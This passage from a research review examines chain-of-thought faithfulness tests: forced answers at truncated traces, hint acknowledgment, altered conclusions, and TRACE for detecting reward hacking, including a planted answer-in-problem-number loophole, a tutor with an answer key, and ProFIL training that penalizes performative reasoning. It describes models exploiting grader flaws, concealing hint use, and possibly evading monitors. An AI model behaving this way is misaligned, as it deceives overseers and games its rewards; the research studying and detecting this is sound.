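The stated answer had a much larger effect than the steps. But when the stated answer was wrong, correct steps still raised accuracy by 38 points for the smaller model and about 31 points for the larger one.

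This copying doesn't mean the models settled on an answer before reasoning. Garcia found early commitment in fewer than 5% of cases when models generated solutions themselves. A model may work out its answer step by step while writing, then copy the result when it reads the finished text. Forcing an answer after the conclusion reveals the copying but not the earlier reasoning.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* found that deleting a trace also reveals little about how strongly a model defers to it. The researchers prepared two versions of a text that gave different answers to the same question, for example by changing Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. A model wrote a trace based on the first version, then had to answer the question when given the second. In one setup, the researchers put the trace in the model's reasoning section and closed that section, as in a forced-answer test.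 In the other, they sent the trace in a new user message, followed by the second version of the text.

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, GPT-OSS 20B followed the current text over the trace in 24.0% of conflicts between them in the first setup and 78.0% in the second. When the trace and the text agreed, deleting the trace lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both setups. Across three models and two question sets, the rate of following the current text differed between setups by 29.9 to 60.6 points, while the effect of deleting the trace differed by at most 4.7 points. The order of the trace and the text accounted for most of the difference between setups in two of the three models.

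It makes sense to report forced-answer results separately for cuts made before and after the answer first appears in the trace. Suppose 100 traces are cut at 80% of their length, and the eventual answer has already appeared in 60 of them. The forced answer matches it in 57 of those 60 and in 12 of the other 40. The overall match rate is 69%, but it is only 30% where the model could not copy the answer. A match before the answer appears shows that the model could produce it from the question and the partial reasoning, whereas a later match may show only that the model can find the answer in the text.

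We can't infer from the 30% how the other 60 traces would have fared if the answer hadn't appeared, because those traces probably belong to easier questions. An experimenter can estimate this by deleting the stated answer and keeping everything else. Replacing the stated answer with a wrong one shows how strongly the model follows it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant passage. Depending on the model, 39.9% to 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong, even though the model still had all the evidence.

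### Hints and altered conclusions

Other tests change the question or the content of the trace instead of its length, and so detect different failures:

| Test | What the experimenter changes | Failure it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | The length of the trace | Reasoning that continues after the answer is available | Influences that the trace omits |
| Inserted steps | A step within the trace | Reasoning that neither corrects nor follows an earlier step | Influences from outside the trace |
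| Altered conclusion | The end of the trace | A final answer that departs from the trace's conclusion | An answer fixed before the trace began |
| Hints | The question | An influence that the trace doesn't mention | Influences that the experimenter didn't add |

A trace can pass one test and fail another. A model that openly says it is relying on a hint and then writes a long justification passes the hint test, but its forced answers may match its final answer from the first sentence. If a model needs its full trace to reach an answer but hides that a hint guided it, it fails the hint test even though its forced answers match only late in the trace.

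In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from the user. When a hint changed the answer, automatic judges checked whether the trace acknowledged it. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. By hint type, it was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency, at 35.5%, and for suggestions meant to test flattery, at 53.9%. Young cites earlier work by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

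These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for user suggestions, agreement between classifiers was sometimes barely above chance. The percentages also depend on which part of the output researchers examine. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of reasoning sections but only 28.6% of final replies. Young interprets this gap as a sign that models suppress the information, but replies may also omit it simply because they are shorter.

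Xiong and colleagues also examined how the final answer depends on the end of the trace. They added a different conclusion to completed traces, either as a bare statement or with a plausible argument written by another model. The tested model then answered either immediately or after its usual explanation, so the experiment directly compares forced answers from complete traces with ordinary answers.

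On GPQA Diamond, the forced and ordinary answers agreed in 49% to 84% of cases, depending on the model. Forced answers usually followed the altered conclusion more closely than ordinary answers did. With a bare statement, R1-Distill-7B gave the new conclusion in 76.8% of forced answers but only 23.1% of answers that followed an explanation. In one QwQ-32B example, the trace ended by choosing B and the forced answer was B, but the ordinary answer was A. Forcing an answer after the complete trace can therefore exaggerate how closely the model's ordinary answer follows that trace.

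If a trace supports C throughout but an added sentence changes its conclusion to B, a model that answers C has arguably followed the reasoning better than one that answers B. Xiong and colleagues count the answer C as inconsistent with the trace, but acknowledge that departing from the altered conclusion can improve accuracy. Their versions with a plausible argument reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the original argument is still in the trace.

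These results also suggest limits to the copying that Garcia found. When the altered conclusion was a bare statement, QwQ-32B gave it in only 11.7% of forced answers on GPQA Diamond. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, the outdated conclusion came from the model's own trace, and models repeated it in 65.6% to 87.0% of conflicts when the trace was in their reasoning section. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and questions differ, but models may be more likely to repeat a conclusion when the rest of the trace supports it.

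## Can early answers reveal reasoning that rests on a shortcut?

Early forced answers can reveal a shortcut if the model answers the same problem much later when the shortcut isn't available. A single early answer is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a model can also answer early when the problem is easy.

The best-known use of this idea is to detect *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its answers are graded instead of doing the task. If the trace mentions the flaw, a reader can catch it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, studied the harder case where the trace looks like an ordinary solution. They reasoned that a model exploits a flaw when that is easier than solving the task, so it should need less of its trace to earn the reward.

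Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation (TRACE) is a forced-answer test in which a verifier, usually a program, grades the answers at each cut. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of pass rate against the fraction of the trace provided. If the pass rates after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the trace are 0%, 0%, 20%, 60% and 100%, the trapezoidal rule gives a score of 0.325. If the pass rate is 80% at the start and 100% at every later cut, the score is 0.975.

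TRACE grades forced answers with the same reward the model was trained on, including the loophole. In one experiment, the verifier accepted negative numbers whether or not they were correct. A model that answered −22, −1 and −5 at successive cuts would pass every time, so a high score doesn't mean that any one answer persisted. (TRACE is unrelated to Yu and colleagues' TrAC. It also shares its name with a set of 517 coding records in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026).)

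### What TRACE detected

Wang and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks and trained small open models on these tasks. Some loopholes were in the verifier, and others were in the prompt, where the correct answer to a mathematics problem appeared in place of the problem number.

One such problem, numbered 0, asks how many carrots a horse can earn by moving around a chessboard like a knight. In its trace, the model calculates that the horse earns 128 carrots and pays 126, leaving 2. It then concludes that the maximum is 0, without mentioning the problem number. When the researchers removed the number, the model no longer corrected its answer to 0.

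Wang and colleagues decided whether a response was a hack by comparing its TRACE score with the model's average score before training on the loophole. They also tested monitors, language models that read the whole trace and judged whether the solution was genuine. According to the abstract, TRACE improved detection by over 65% compared with a 72-billion-parameter monitor in mathematics, and by over 30% compared with a 32-billion-parameter monitor in programming. It is unclear from the abstract whether these are relative gains or percentage points.

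In a more realistic test, only part of the training data had a loophole, about 25% for the prompt version and 50% for the verifier version. Once the 3-billion-parameter model began to hack, TRACE quickly reached an F1 score above 0.8, while the monitor's score stayed lower. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged.

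Monitors were better at detecting shortcuts that required some written work. When the prompt contained 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model had to write out the calculation, and the largest monitor could detect it. TRACE is therefore most useful for shortcuts that need no written work, which a reader is most likely to miss.

The comparison with the model's earlier score has two weaknesses. If the original model already exploited some hints, the threshold is too high and TRACE misses hacks. If training makes the model write more after it has found an answer, its scores rise even on problems it solves without using a loophole. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this increase on problems known to have no loophole, but leave this to future work.

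They also used TRACE to look for an unknown loophole. A program sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score alone, and a language model compared the groups and found that answers were hidden in the problem numbers. They had told the language model in its prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning, so it didn't find the loophole unaided. The scores still helped, since the language model didn't find the loophole when a monitor had sorted the responses.

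### A tutor with an answer key

In *Detecting Answer-Driven Reasoning in LLM-Based Educational Tutors via Truncated Chain-of-Thought Auditing*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) applied TRACE to a tutor that may see the teacher's answer key. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct explained 1,000 GSM8K problems under three conditions: with no key, with the correct key, and with a wrong key that was always one more than the correct answer. With either key, the prompt told the model to write as if it were deriving the answer from the problem. The researchers forced one answer at each of five points in every explanation (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) and compared each with the correct answer.

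| Condition | Final answer correct (%) | Forced answer correct at 10% (%) | Median TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 78.2 | 11.3 | 0.375 |
| Correct key | 89.1 | 99.7 | 0.900 |
| Wrong key | 61.3 | 5.1 | 0.125 |

The curve starts at 10% of the explanation, so the highest possible score is 0.9. With the correct key, the typical explanation reached that maximum.

Because every problem appears in all three conditions, problem difficulty can't explain the difference between them. No problem had a forced answer at 10% that passed without the key but failed with the correct key. Final accuracy doesn't explain the difference either. On 746 problems, the final answer was correct both with no key and with the correct key. The score was higher with the key on 697 of these and lower on one. The key must have made the correct answer available earlier.

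A high score on one explanation supports a much weaker conclusion. Even without a key, 113 explanations passed at 10%. Suppose a tutoring service produces 1,000 explanations like these, and the model saw the key for 100 of them. About 100 explanations written with the key would pass at 10%, but so would about 102 of the 900 written without it. Only about half of the flagged explanations would have been written with the key. That share would be smaller for a more capable model, which could solve more of the problems immediately.

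*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) includes an early answer that did not rest on a shortcut. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had to identify which of five runners had the highest average speed. After the first step, an estimate from the model's activations gave the correct runner a probability of 0.97. The model then spent ten more steps calculating the speeds, all correctly, and the estimate never moved by more than 0.03. If the model had also answered correctly when forced to answer that early, TRACE would have scored this trace like a hack.

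Pairing also can't detect use of the key on easy problems that the model can answer immediately without it. Both explanations pass early, so the pair shows no difference even if the model used the key when it had one.

### What the early answer came from

In the tutoring experiment, the key was still in the prompt when the researchers forced an answer, so the model could have copied it without using the explanation. The revised version of the paper tests this possibility. With the key visible, forced answers were almost always correct even without an explanation. When the researchers removed the key from the prompt before forcing an answer, early accuracy for explanations written with the key fell to roughly the level of those written without it.

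The near-perfect early answers therefore showed that the model could read the key, but not that the key had shaped the explanation. For example, the model was given a wrong key of 53 for a problem whose correct answer is 52. Its forced answer was 53 at every cut up to 75%, but it finished its explanation with 52, so it had worked out the answer despite the key. With the correct key, the forced answers were 52 throughout, as they would be whether the model worked out the answer or copied it.

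The test with a wrong key is better evidence that final answers sometimes depended on the key. Final accuracy fell from 78.2% without a key to 61.3% with the wrong one, so the model missed at least 169 problems that it solved without a key. But it answered 613 problems correctly despite the wrong key, so the key's influence was much weaker than one might infer from the 99.7% early pass rate.

The same concern applies to the hints in Wang and colleagues' prompts, which also remained visible when the model was forced to answer. But they gave the same prompts to models that had not learned to hack, and those models passed only once their reasoning had reached the answer, so the hint alone was not enough to produce early passes. Removing the hint before forcing an answer would show how much the trace contributed.

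Early passes in the tutoring study did not always persist. Of the 997 explanations that passed at 10% with the correct key, 80 failed after the complete explanation. Another 33 failed at an intermediate cut but passed again at the end. In the problem for one of the 80, every second glass costs $3 instead of $5, so 16 glasses cost $64. The forced answer was correct through 75% of the explanation. The model then changed the discount pattern, counted five glasses at $5 and eleven at $3, and got $58. The last forced answer followed this mistake even though the key was still in the prompt.

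TRACE needs a verifier, but *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) describes a version that compares forced answers with the model's own final answer, so it could be used where no one knows the correct answer. In a test on 50 GSM8K problems, each run with and without the answer as a hint, it clearly distinguished the two conditions. It would probably miss the negative-number loophole, though, because a model exploiting that loophole can keep changing its answer and still earn the reward each time.

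### Training models to write less after an early answer

*Drop the Act* uses early answers to change how a model reasons rather than to detect shortcuts. Its method, Probe-Filtered Reinforcement Learning (ProFIL), discourages models from deliberating further once they can give the correct answer.

The researchers first find each trace's commitment point, the paragraph after which the forced answer is first correct, and label every later step *performative*. In programming, a forced answer counts as correct if the program passes more than half its tests. In tool use, the cutoff is normally the first completed tool call in the text.

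They then train an activation probe to predict these labels, to avoid forcing an answer at every step during the main training. On held-out traces, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.924 to 0.991. The probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the new traces, so the model being trained can't lower the probe's score by changing its own activations, although it can still change what it writes.

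For each problem, the model writes several traces, eight in most of the experiments. Ordinary training rewards correct answers and reinforces traces whose reward is above the group's average. ProFIL also averages the probe's score over each trace. If that average reaches a threshold, the trace receives no reward and is left out of the update.

Suppose four of eight traces are correct. Ordinary training centers and scales the rewards, which gives each correct trace a weight of +1 and each incorrect one −1. If ProFIL filters out two of the correct traces, their weights become 0. The mean reward falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43, so each remaining correct trace gets a weight of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. The model then learns mostly from correct traces that the probe classifies as free of unnecessary steps.

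Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, were trained with ProFIL on four kinds of task. According to the abstract, performative reasoning fell by 11% to 100% and traces became 4% to 19% shorter, while accuracy stayed the same or improved. The share of steps the probe flagged fell from 32.8% to 13.0% on programming problems and from 1.4% to 0.4% on GSM8K. On MMLU-Redux, the share was 1.8% with and without ProFIL at the default threshold, so the benefit there is doubtful.

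These shares come from the probe that the training used as a filter, so they are not independent evidence. The researchers therefore asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the programming traces without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 49% of them faithful after ordinary training and 73% after ProFIL. Like the human labels discussed earlier, these ratings don't show that the traces are causally faithful.

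Shorter traces don't explain the improvement, since a penalty on length raised the share of flagged steps on programming problems to 45.8%. The text that ProFIL removed seems to have been mostly repetition. Among the ordinary traces with the most flagged steps, 72% had a section that repeated the solution under a heading such as "Approach" or "Explanation", and no trace had such a section after ProFIL.

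The paper says that a lower threshold protects the few correct traces on hard programming problems, but under its published algorithm a lower threshold removes more traces. The same happened in the paper's simulation, where a threshold of 0.28 filtered 21% of traces, compared with 13% at 0.5.

Wang and colleagues had warned against a similar use of TRACE because they expected that models penalized for early passes during training would learn to show the hack only after the full trace. *Drop the Act* offers some evidence that its models did not evade the probe, which still separated performative from faithful programming traces perfectly after training. But the labels for this check came from forced answers, so the check can't reveal mistakes in the labeling rule.

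### Steps that restore a lost answer

Like the paper's score for redundant reasoning, the labeling rule doesn't require the first correct answer to persist. It therefore also labels steps as performative when they recover a correct answer the model had lost. In Dalton's addition experiments, it would often give this label to the steps that completed the sum and brought the correct answer back.

*Drop the Act* says its method preserves self-correction by construction, but this is true only of corrections made before the first correct forced answer. In one of its two examples, a model has to find how many notes someone added to a stack of 80 to make 243. Its forced answer is 80 at first and becomes correct, 163, only at step 6, so the method keeps the earlier steps. The other example also goes from wrong to right. Neither shows what happens when a correct forced answer becomes wrong and then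 correct again. The paper also varies the probe's threshold over four values, but this doesn't test the labeling rule, because the probe learned from the same labels each time.

The rule can mislabel a step even without a reversal. It already counts a program that passes six of ten tests as correct, so it labels a later step performative even if that step makes the program pass the other four.

*Drop the Act* reports that, in ordinary training on programming problems, accuracy was about 33% for the third of traces with the most performative reasoning and 9% for the third with the least. It interprets performative reasoning as a ritual that models add to problems they can already solve. However, part of the relationship between performative reasoning and accuracy follows from the labeling rule, because a trace that never produces a correct forced answer can't contain a performative step.

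Mislabeled steps may do limited damage, since ProFIL filters traces by their average score and accuracy did not fall. But gains elsewhere could offset the loss of some useful corrections, leaving average accuracy unchanged. Counting how often a labeled step restores a lost answer would show the size of the problem.

Labeling only the steps after Dalton's stable point would avoid much of this problem, and the researchers could do this in training because they already have the complete traces. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked instead for the point where a model moves from passing guesses to a stable, high-confidence answer. Their probes could detect this change from activations, even on new kinds of task. Stopping models there shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

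The choice of label can also change how much reasoning appears redundant. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which studied models choosing their next action, the median point of commitment was 49% of the way through the trace, but the median point after which the probability of the eventual action stayed above 0.8 was 65%.
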